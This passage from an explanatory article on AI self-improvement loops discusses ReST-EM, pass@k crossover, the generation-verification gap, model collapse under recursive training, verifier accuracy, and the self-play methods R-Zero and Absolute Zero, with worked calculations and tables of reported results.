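The ReST-EM results fit this arithmetic. Only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems had at least one correct model-written solution, so about a third of the problems supplied no training data. The biggest improvements came on problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time before retraining. Gains were smaller on problems it solved less than 25% of the time, even though those had the most room for improvement.

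### New ability, or more reliable ability?

A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts has some ability to solve it. If training raises that to 19 in 20, it is not obvious whether the model has learned something new or has become more consistent at something it could already do. Researchers study the question with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct:

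pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.05, pass@1 is 5%, but pass@64 is 96%. A model that nearly always fails on a single attempt may therefore solve the problem almost every time if it gets 64. The pass@k for a whole test is the average over all its problems.

PaLM 2-L already had much of the ability it showed after ReST-EM training. When Singh and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from the model before this training and took the most common one, it scored 44.0% on MATH without needing an answer key. That is higher than the trained model's 41.9% with a single answer. Much of the effect of training was to make a single answer nearly as good as the original model's vote, but training also raised the score with the same voting to 48.8%.

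The strongest evidence that training adds no new ability comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

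Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64. Suppose a base model solves problem A 50% of the time and problem B 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 27.5% and its average pass@64 is 98%. If training raises A's success rate to 95% but lowers B's to zero, average pass@1 rises to 47.5% and average pass@64 falls to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with more problems near 100% success and more at zero after training.

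Correct answers at large k could be lucky guesses, so they read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On a set from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the base model produced at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Their claim that all of the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model is less secure, because it rests partly on an analysis of only two problems, which showed that the base model already gave high probability to the trained model's solutions.

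By contrast, a model distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, by training on its solutions, outperformed its base model at every k. This supports the distinction between training a model on its own output and giving it new knowledge from a teacher.

The crossover matters more when something can pick out the right answer. If a model is right once in 256 attempts and nobody can tell which attempt it was, that success is useless, and a user is much better off with the trained model. A data loop has a verifier, however, so it can get new training data from an unsolved problem whenever at least one attempt succeeds. Training that raises pass@1 while lowering pass@256 therefore reduces the supply of new data for later rounds.

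The narrowing isn't inevitable. Singh and colleagues found that PaLM 2-L after ReST-EM beat the original at every k they tested, though its lead was usually largest at k = 1. ReST-EM ran for only a few rounds, limited the number of solutions per problem and restarted from the original model each round. Any of these choices might have preserved variety, but neither paper isolates their effects. Yue and colleagues found that sampling 32 solutions per problem instead of 8 during training helped slightly, and that making the trained model's output more random recovered only part of the loss.

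They left open whether much longer training would eventually beat the base model at large k. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, argues that prolonged RL on a varied set of tasks can find solutions that the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling. If that is right, the crossover reflects how people had been training models rather than a limit of the method. But prolonged training on more varied tasks also requires more computing power and more problems, so even a clear success would not show that the loop sustains itself on constant inputs.

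The dispute was still unresolved in June 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose full title ends with "Beyond the Base Model", restates Yue and colleagues' question as a claim. A curriculum orders training problems, typically from easy to hard, which could plausibly help a model learn from problems it rarely solves at first. A problem with a 0.1% success rate has only a 3% chance of yielding a correct solution in 32 attempts. If practice on slightly easier problems raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 81%, and the problem starts to supply training data.

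STaR is an early example. At first, GPT-J could hardly add two-digit numbers, even with worked examples, and it almost always failed on longer sums. Without hints, it generally had to become good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next. After 16 rounds of STaR, its accuracy on sums of up to five digits was 89.5%. In another experiment, the researchers added longer sums and used hints, and the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums although it had never trained on any that long. This is hard to explain as only a gain in consistency. But addition is unusually well suited to this method, because a longer sum repeats the same operation and anyone can generate problems of every length.

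When a task has many steps, greater reliability at each step can also give an agent a new ability. An agent that must get 20 steps right in a row completes the task in about 1% of attempts if it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and in about 36% if it succeeds 95% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it now produces plenty of successful attempts to train on, where before it produced almost none. This matters more for agents than for the short question-and-answer problems in these studies. Yue and colleagues suggest that their models may have found nothing new because they did not interact repeatedly with an environment.

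### When the model is its own verifier

ReST-EM relies on an answer key or a set of tests. Most questions have neither, so researchers have tried letting the model judge its own attempts. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much this can help with a quantity they call the generation-verification gap. It is the improvement in accuracy from filtering a model's answers by the verifier's judgement, before any training:

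gap = accuracy of the filtered answers − accuracy of all the answers.

For example, if 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 48% of those it approves are correct, the gap is 8 percentage points. Training on the approved answers can then raise the model's accuracy to about 48%, if it learns to imitate them well. If the gap is zero, the approved answers are no more likely to be correct than the model's answers overall, so training on them offers no improvement.

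The gap varied widely between tasks. On trivia questions it was under one point for every model in one family, including a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% of the questions correctly. Recognising the right fact seems to take the same knowledge as recalling it. That model solved only 9% of small sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, but its gap on them was 17 points. Smaller models in the family gained almost nothing on sudoku, apparently because they couldn't check a grid either. With many judging methods, small models also had no positive gap on mathematics.

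Song and colleagues then ran the loop repeatedly on GSM8K, with models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and not noticeably more slowly for larger models. Pass@k rose at small k and fell at large k, the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues later found with an external checker. A likely cause is that a model tends to reject correct but unusual answers, so it settles on a wrong answer to some questions.

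Another of their experiments suggests why the gap should close. They paired models of different sizes, with one generating answers and the other judging them. For a given judge, the gap shrank as the generator became stronger, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. A loop that improves generation faster than judgement will therefore narrow the gap. Requiring an answer to pass several kinds of self-check usually widened the gap, since the checks often disagreed, but this only means the loop starts with a larger gap.

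They also found that some apparent self-improvement was only better formatting. For two of the models, accuracy after the first round rose by more than the gap could explain, because the models had learned to put the answer where the scoring program looked for it. Song and colleagues accept that mastering simple tasks might improve performance on harder ones, as in the 20-step example, but they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

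The same measure explains why training with an external checker saturates. If the checker accepts only correct answers, filtering raises the accuracy on a problem from p to 100%, a gap of 1 − p, as long as at least one attempt succeeds. The loop stops improving the model when it always or never solves each problem, unless practice on some problems makes others solvable. This is because the gap is zero on problems it always solves, and there are no correct answers to keep for the rest. Success rates in Yue and colleagues' study were moving towards these extremes.

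Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain more generally how a model can improve by using its own judgement. Self-training can't create information that the model lacks, but it can make existing information easier to access. This process, which they call sharpening, shifts probability towards the answers that the model rates highest.

Huang and colleagues' main example of a rating is the probability a model gives to a complete answer. Models write one token at a time, and the most probable first token may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. It starts with "B" the other 40% of the time and continues the same way in about 90% of those cases, so that answer has a probability of about 36%. Always picking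 the most probable next token would produce an "A" answer and miss the most probable one. Generating many complete answers and comparing their probabilities would find it, and training on the answers selected this way teaches the model to produce such answers directly. In the experiments, picking the most probable of 50 answers often beat choosing token by token, without any outside feedback.

The cost depends on what they call coverage, which is how much probability the original model already gives to its best-rated answer, y*. They measure it as

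C = E[ 1 / p(y* | x) ],

the average number of samples needed to see that answer once. If its probability is 5% on every question, C is 20, and if it is 0.1%, C is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that works only by sampling from the original model and scoring the results needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to C. This is the shortage of data on hard problems in another form. RL that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid the dependence on C under additional mathematical assumptions, because it no longer draws all its samples from the original model. That gives some theoretical support to those who blame the crossover on poor exploration.

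Under the sharpening account, gains should level off even when coverage is good. Once the model nearly always gives the answer it rates highest, training has little probability left to shift toward that answer. If the answer is wrong, the loop has made the model more consistently wrong, and further rounds can't correct it. Further progress requires information from outside the model, which in ReST-EM came from answer keys and test cases for fewer than ten thousand problems.

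## Model collapse: what happens when nothing checks the data

AlphaProof and ReST-EM train only on attempts that pass a check. A model can also train on an earlier model's output without any check, and this may happen by accident as AI-written text spreads across the web. In the best-known experiments on unchecked training, errors build up from one generation of models to the next and rare content disappears. The errors threaten agents less because developers usually filter trajectories, but filtering can't restore behaviour that the trajectories never contained.

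### Training on the last model's output

The standard reference is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation of the model. That generation wrote the data for the one after it, and so on.

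They measured performance on real articles by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, which trained only on generated text, did worse. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of between 20 and 28 points. When the researchers added a random 10% of the original data to every generation's training set, performance fell only slightly. (Those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the extra data may not explain the whole difference.)

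The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a muddled but recognisable paragraph on architecture. From the same passage, the fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition didn't help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare content in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Early collapse is easier to miss because most of the output still looks normal.

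### Why variety shrinks

A simple example with a bell curve shows the mechanism. The first generation of data is 100 numbers drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each later generation is 100 numbers drawn from a new bell curve fitted to the previous generation.

One common way to estimate the variance is to add up the squared distances from the sample's own mean and divide by 100. The sample's mean lies closer to the draws than the true mean does, so on average this estimate is 1% too low. If v₀ is the original variance, the expected variance after t generations is

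E[v_t] = 0.99ᵗ · v₀,

which is about 37% of the original after 100 generations. The mean also wanders at random, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over the same period.

Rare values disappear much faster than the variance shrinks. At the start, about 1 draw in 370 falls more than three standard deviations from the mean. When the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value and the mean hasn't moved, only about 1 in 1.4 million falls beyond that same distance.

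Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias, so the expected variance no longer falls. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that with a fixed sample size the variance still goes to zero eventually. Each generation multiplies it by a random factor, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant. After 100 generations, the median variance is about 36% of the original with the correction and about 13% without it.

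All of this comes from finite samples, and larger samples reduce it. With 10,000 draws per generation, the expected variance after 100 generations would be 99% of the original, even without the correction. Finite samples also lose rare events in text. If a phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each document, 1,000 documents will miss it 37% of the time, and a model that only reproduces phrases from its training data will then never produce it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) studies a simple statistical model of language in which finite sampling is the only source of error, and finds that training on synthetic data alone always ends in collapse.

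Other errors come from the model, and more samples don't remove them. A single bell curve can't represent data with two separate peaks, so it puts too much probability in the gap between them. By itself, this error distorts the data only once, because the next bell curve can fit the first one's output perfectly. The training procedure can add distortions in every generation, for example through the choice of objective. Sampling noise can make these errors worse, because a model flexible enough to fit the data closely can also fit the noise.

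### Keeping the old data

In the bell-curve example and the harsher of the two OPT-125m experiments, each new dataset replaces the old one. Developers have little reason to throw away good data, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, where each model trains on the original data plus everything earlier models generated.

They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of very simple children's stories. For a model with 9 million parameters, replacement raised the test loss (lower is better) from 1.82 to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. Under accumulation, the loss fell slightly, to 1.74, by the fourth. Part of the difference was the amount of data, because the accumulated dataset keeps growing. But when the researchers generated a fully synthetic dataset of the same size as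 the accumulated one, the loss at the fourth generation was still 2.18. Accumulation works by keeping the first dataset, which doesn't have to be written by people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories that served as "real" data in this experiment.

Making the generated text less random did a lot of harm under replacement. When the researchers lowered the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens, the loss reached 9.85 by the tenth generation. This suggests that Shumailov and colleagues' results were partly due to their use of beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations and so removes rare text from the next model's training data.

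Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression. Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of examples that each generation adds, and σ² the variance of the noise. The first model's error is then σ²d/(T − d − 1). Under replacement, generation n has n times that error. Under accumulation, the multiplier is

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the model by 1/i as much as it would have alone, and squaring the error turns this into 1/i².

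| Generation | Replace, fixed amount of data | Replace, growing amount of data | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

The error in the last column stays bounded, which is reassuring about collapse. But no later model is better than the first, so the result doesn't support the bootstrapping argument. Similarly, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work showing that accumulated training data can include so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data.

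Accumulation also didn't fully preserve rare details. In an experiment with an image generator trained on photographs of faces, the error still rose, though far more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces continued to vary in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories.

### How much harm can a small share do?

The most pessimistic result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They show that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data eventually stops helping, as long as the synthetic share stays the same. In the simplest version of their regression model, with many more examples than parameters, the test error is approximately

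σ²d/n + p²c²,

where n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic data deviates from the real data. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't.

That second term can be small, though. If σ² and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% adds an error of only 0.0001, and the error from ordinary noise doesn't fall to that level until the dataset has 10,000 examples per parameter. With a synthetic share of one third, the added error is 0.11, and the noise error falls to that level at about nine examples per parameter. So "collapse" here means that improvement stops, which may happen when the error is already too small for anyone to notice.

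Dohmatob and colleagues also find that giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the floor unless it eliminates nearly all of them. In a test with GPT-2 models on simple stories, they found that moderate amounts of synthetic data slowed the improvement from additional training data. They expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment didn't reach that point.

Larger experiments are more encouraging. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. With larger datasets, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on ordinary web text. Textbook-style text that a model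 wrote from scratch gave notably worse results than web text when used alone, and also gave worse results when it made up two thirds of a mixture.

The best share of rephrased text was about 30%. Kang and colleagues also extrapolated to unlimited data and model size, and estimated that training on almost every dataset containing synthetic text would give a lower loss than training on web text alone. This conflicts with a simple reading of the 1% result. The conflict may arise because the theory assumes the real data matches the test data, whereas Kang and colleagues trained on unfiltered web pages and tested mostly on more carefully chosen sources. Rewriting a messy page in the style of Wikipedia may remove more errors than it adds. But the word frequencies of the rephrased text were no closer to those of the test data, so the reason for the gain isn't settled.

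These results provide limited support for the data loop. Kang and colleagues tested only one round. Their main generator had 7 billion parameters, more than any model trained on its output, so part of the gain may be distillation. But a larger generator wasn't always better. For a 1-billion-parameter model, text from a 70-billion-parameter generator was no more useful than text from an 8-billion-parameter one.

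Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), gets closer to self-improvement with a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. The model starts with a fixed amount of human text and generates additional pretraining text itself, without distillation from an instruction-tuned model (one already trained to follow requests). Yang reports that this improves the model's basic pretraining capabilities. Even without new facts, additional text can make existing information easier to learn, much as Huang and colleagues' sharpening makes a model's existing knowledge easier to use. The content of the human text still limits these gains, so they could delay the data shortage without ending it.

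### What a verifier changes

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues argue that generated data often contains good answers that the model can't pick out by itself. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to calculate the eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches space) of 5 × 5 matrices. Its normal answer was within 1% of the correct one 20.2% of the time. When they kept 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time. The candidate the model rated highest was that accurate only 19.2% of the time.

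They then trained new models on the generated answers. Training on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the size of the original training set, produced a model worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Even a very poor verifier could prevent collapse. The new model roughly matched the generator when the verifier accepted every accurate answer and about 54% of the inaccurate ones. By the formula in the section on AlphaProof, only about a third of the accepted answers would have been accurate. Many of the inaccurate ones were near misses, which probably still taught the model something.

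For questions with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues derive an exact threshold. If the verifier accepts a share φ of correct answers and a share ψ of wrong ones, the generator's error rate can be as high as

p* = φ / (φ + ψ)

before training fails. Below p*, the new model becomes perfectly accurate, and above it the model learns the opposite of the truth. This is equivalent to requiring that more than half of the accepted answers be correct. With no verifier, p* is 50%. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%.

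The sharp jump depends on errors averaging out over unlimited data, which requires the verifier to judge each example independently. A real verifier may repeat the same mistake on every similar example, and then more data only reinforces the mistake. Most real tasks also have more than two possible answers, so the 50% rule is a poor guide to them.

In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on one eighth of a set of news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that overlapped most with the professional ones. Training on these gave better results than training on all the professional summaries. The selection relied on the professional summaries, though, so the method still needed human data.

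Without the human summaries, Llama 3 was little better than random selection at choosing among Llama 2's summaries, even though it wrote better summaries itself. Llama 2 did better at choosing among its own, and the model trained on its selections outperformed the generator. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to the model being able to select from many articles that the generator hadn't trained on. For an agent, the equivalent would be a supply of new tasks.

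### Which findings apply to agents

None of these experiments trained agents, so applying their results to the data loop takes some inference. Trajectories differ from ordinary generated text because they include observations, such as error messages, that come from outside the model. Each round therefore adds some real data, as Shumailov and colleagues did by keeping 10% of the original text. But the agent chooses what to observe, so if it never uses a debugger, its successors won't learn about debuggers from its trajectories.

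Developers usually filter trajectories too, so Feng and colleagues' results are a better guide than the experiments without any checking. Filtering protects against collapse only while the filter remains accurate. In R-Zero, for example, the training answers became less accurate as the model wrote harder problems for itself.

Developers can also keep the original data or, like the ReST-EM researchers, start every round from the original model. Restarting may not be enough on its own, because in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, later generations of models also started from a model trained on real text and still got worse.

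The collapse experiments also count any departure from the original data as an error. That makes sense for a model of Wikipedia, but a data loop has to depart from human data to go beyond human ability. If AlphaProof finds a correct proof that no mathematician would have written, it has moved away from the original distribution and improved the training data. A rise in perplexity on human text therefore isn't, by itself, evidence that a data loop is failing.

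Agents can still lose rare behaviour even if every accepted attempt is correct. Suppose an agent uses an unusual way of finding bugs in 1% of its attempts, and it works exactly as often as the usual way, so a perfect verifier favours neither. If the agent makes 32 attempts at each problem, as in ReST-EM, there is a 72% chance that none of the attempts at a given problem uses the unusual method. If the method is useful for thousands of problems, it will still appear somewhere in the data. But if only a handful of problems need it, a whole round can easily produce no examples of it, and the next agent may be less likely to try it.

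Filtering does help when the rare method is better. If it succeeds twice as often as the usual one, its odds among the accepted attempts double each round. With enough samples, and an agent that learns those proportions exactly, the rare method would grow from 1% of attempts to more than half in seven rounds. But it first has to appear in the data, and in a small sample that depends on chance.

The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found after training with checkable answers looks like an early stage of this loss. The face generator gives some reason to think such losses are reversible. Glasses and hats had become rare in the faces it generated freely, but it still drew them accurately when researchers gave it photographs to reproduce. An agent might likewise keep a skill it has almost stopped using, and new tasks that require the skill could then bring it back.

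Average scores can hide the problem because rare behaviour contributes little to them. Measuring success over many attempts, or on a separate set of unusual tasks, would reveal it sooner.

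## R-Zero and Absolute Zero: models that write their own problems

ReST-EM stalled partly because people had to write its problems. R-Zero and Absolute Zero, both from 2025, have the model write the problems too. Each starts with a pretrained language model and trains it without further human-written questions or answers. The "zero" in their names refers only to this later stage, since the pretrained models had already learned from a great deal of human mathematics and code.

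Language models can write endless problems, but it is harder to get reliable answers to them and to keep them difficult enough to learn from without being impossible.

### Absolute Zero: Python supplies the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train one model in two roles, proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it, and Python runs the program to get the output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, and the input is 4, so the output is 11. The solver might then face any of three tasks:

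- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 4, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 11, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

Python checks every answer by running code. In abduction, any input that gives the right output counts as correct. In induction, the solver sees only half of the input-output pairs, and its program must also work on the other half, which makes it harder to pass by memorising examples.

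Python also filters the proposals, rejecting programs that crash, use packages that could damage the system, or give different outputs when run twice. The output of a program that passes is correct by definition, so nobody has to write the answers, and they stay accurate as the programs get harder.

Training started from a single program, which returned its input unchanged. The proposer received earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. It later produced text-manipulation puzzles, standard algorithm exercises and a calculation of a triangle's area from its sides.

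To keep the tasks at a useful level, training also rewards the proposer. The solver attempts each task several times, and if s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.

Tasks that the solver always or never solves earn nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty, but it gives the highest reward to a task that the solver manages just once. Chance pulls the target back towards the middle, because a very hard task usually produces no successes at all. If the true success rate is p and the solver makes n attempts, the average reward is

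1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p.

With ten attempts per task, the proposer's average reward is highest for tasks that the solver gets right about 23% of the time. A task with a 1% success rate earns only 0.09 on average. More attempts would push the proposer towards harder tasks.

### Self-written problems against human ones

Zhao and colleagues tested the method mainly on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. One is the general model and the other had extra pretraining on code. They compared the resulting models with ones that other groups had trained by RL on curated problems. The table gives average scores on three coding tests and six mathematics tests, and the overall score is the mean of the two averages.

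| Starting model | RL training data | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General | self-written tasks | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| General | 8,500 curated mathematics problems | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| General | 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Code | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Code | self-written tasks | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
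| Code | 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

Absolute Zero's self-written tasks are roughly competitive with human ones rather than clearly better, which is still impressive for a system that needed no problem set. Its headline result is a 1.8-point lead over the best earlier model of this size (50.4 against 48.6), but the two models had different starting points. Among models trained from the general version, the one trained on 57,000 curated problems beat Absolute Zero, also by 1.8 points. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, curated problems produced a gain of 4.5 points, against 3.2 for Absolute Zero.

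The transfer to mathematics is more striking. All the self-written tasks were about code, yet mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points for the general model and 15.2 for the code model. Models trained on curated coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. The bootstrapping argument depends on this kind of transfer, but mathematics and programming are closely related, and the paper's main tests don't cover less related subjects.

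Part of the gain probably came from ability that the models already had but didn't show on the tests. Before training, the code model with 14 billion parameters scored 20.2 in mathematics, below the 23.9 of the 7-billion-parameter version, though the larger model is unlikely to have had less mathematical ability. After training, it scored 43.0, ahead of the smaller model's 39.1. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the general 7-billion-parameter model also scored 46.7 overall, almost the same as the model that Absolute Zero trained from the same pretrained model.

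Training the proposer contributed relatively little. In one experiment, the researchers trained only the solver and prompted the current model for new tasks. The overall score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method, so about four fifths of the improvement remained. Task variety mattered more, since the score fell to 43.8 when the proposer was no longer given past tasks to differ from.

Absolute Zero updates both roles continuously, so it has no separate rounds to calculate a gain ratio from. On tests similar to the training tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 training steps. Larger models also gained more overall: 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. This fits the claim that better models make better use of the loop, but the larger models' extra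 ability came from more pretraining compute, not from an earlier turn of the cycle.

### R-Zero: the model votes on the answers

Few questions come with a program that computes the answer, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes the answers from the model itself. It makes two copies of a pretrained model, called the Challenger and the Solver, and repeats three steps.

1. **Train the Challenger.** It writes mathematics questions, and a fixed Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. RL rewards the Challenger for questions that split the Solver's answers.
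2. **Build a dataset.** The Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver again answers each one ten times. A question stays in the dataset if between three and seven of the answers match the most common one.
3. **Train the Solver.** RL rewards it for giving the majority answer.

If a is the share of answers that agree with the majority, the Challenger's basic reward is

1 − 2|a − ½|,

which peaks when half of them agree. A penalty reduces the reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The two systems therefore aim at different levels of difficulty, as their rewards for ten attempts show.

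| Successful or agreeing attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

The quantities in the first column also differ. In Absolute Zero an attempt succeeds if it is correct, while in R-Zero it only has to match the most common answer. Suppose the Solver attempts a question ten times and is right four times. If the six wrong answers are all different, the right answer is the most common. If five of the six are the same, that wrong answer is the most common, so the Challenger earns the maximum reward for the question and training then discourages the four correct attempts.

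The filter in step 2 makes this worse in one respect. It removes questions on which eight or more answers agree, because the Solver has little left to learn from them, but the vote is most reliable on those questions. It also removes questions with very little agreement, many of which are ambiguous or badly posed. On balance the filter helps. With Qwen3-4B, removing it lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 47.4 and the average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7. Removing the penalty for repetition instead lowered the mathematics average more, to 45.8.

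### R-Zero's results by round

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of several sizes, using the same recipe in every round. The scores, which are averages over seven mathematics tests, therefore show the gain ratio fairly cleanly.

| Parameters | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
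| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The first round brought most of the improvement for every model. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points in successive rounds, then lost 2.6. The smallest model began to decline after one round, and larger models declined later. The paper concludes that greater size delays the decline but does not prevent it.

In *R-Zero*, a model with 8 billion parameters gained 3.8, 0.9 and 0.4 points over three rounds. The project page, which has figures from an earlier version of the paper, lists gains of 4.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The third gain is smaller than the second in one version and larger in the other, so differences of less than a point aren't very informative. In both versions, about three quarters of the total gain came in round 1.

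Some of that first gain came without training the Challenger. When an untrained Challenger wrote the questions, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 48.6 to 52.1, compared with 53.7 for the full method. Training the Challenger made a larger difference for the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 45.0 with an untrained Challenger and 49.9 with the full method.

R-Zero roughly matched RL on math12k, a set of human-made problems with answers. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.6 with R-Zero and 53.2 with math12k. Training with R-Zero first and then on math12k produced scores of 51.3 at 4 billion parameters and 56.8 at 8 billion, 2.4 and 3.7 points higher than training on math12k alone. The 4-billion-parameter model did best with two rounds of R-Zero before math12k, and a third round lowered its final score to 49.6.

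In the same tests, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero in mathematics by 1.0 to 3.5 points on all four models for which Huang and colleagues report both. The comparison favours R-Zero because it trains on mathematics, whereas Absolute Zero trains on code.

Training on mathematics questions also improved results outside mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on three tests of broader knowledge and reasoning rose from 26.3 to 31.2. Earlier figures showed a much larger gain. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the project page lists the untrained model's score as 37.4, but the conference version of the paper lists it as 50.6, which reduces the gain on this test from about 14 points to about 5. The project page shows that most of the improvement outside mathematics came in the first round, as it did within mathematics.

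### Why harder questions gave worse answers

Huang and colleagues checked the majority answers used for training by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answer 200 questions from each of the first three rounds of the 4-billion-parameter run. The majority answers matched GPT-4o's on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also got harder, since the Solver from the end of round 1 scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third. GPT-4o probably makes more mistakes on harder questions, so its own errors may explain part of the apparent drop.

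Harder tasks also yield worse data when the verifier's error rates stay the same, as with the faulty proof checker in the section on AlphaProof. That checker accepted every correct proof. If a verifier accepts only a share φ of correct attempts, and a share ψ of wrong ones, the correct share of what it keeps at a success rate of p is

φp / (φp + ψ(1 − p)),

For a verifier that accepts 95% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, 1,000 attempts give the following results.

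| Success rate | Correct attempts kept | Wrong attempts kept | Share of kept data that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 95 | 33% |
| 2% | 19 | 98 | 16% |

Passing the verifier multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by φ/ψ, which is 9.5 here, however hard the task is. On hard tasks, the odds start too low for this to be enough. To keep the data 70% correct at a 2% success rate, the verifier would have to accept only about 0.8% of wrong attempts instead of 10%. A loop that moves on to harder tasks therefore needs a verifier that keeps getting stricter, or one like Python that makes almost no mistakes from the start.

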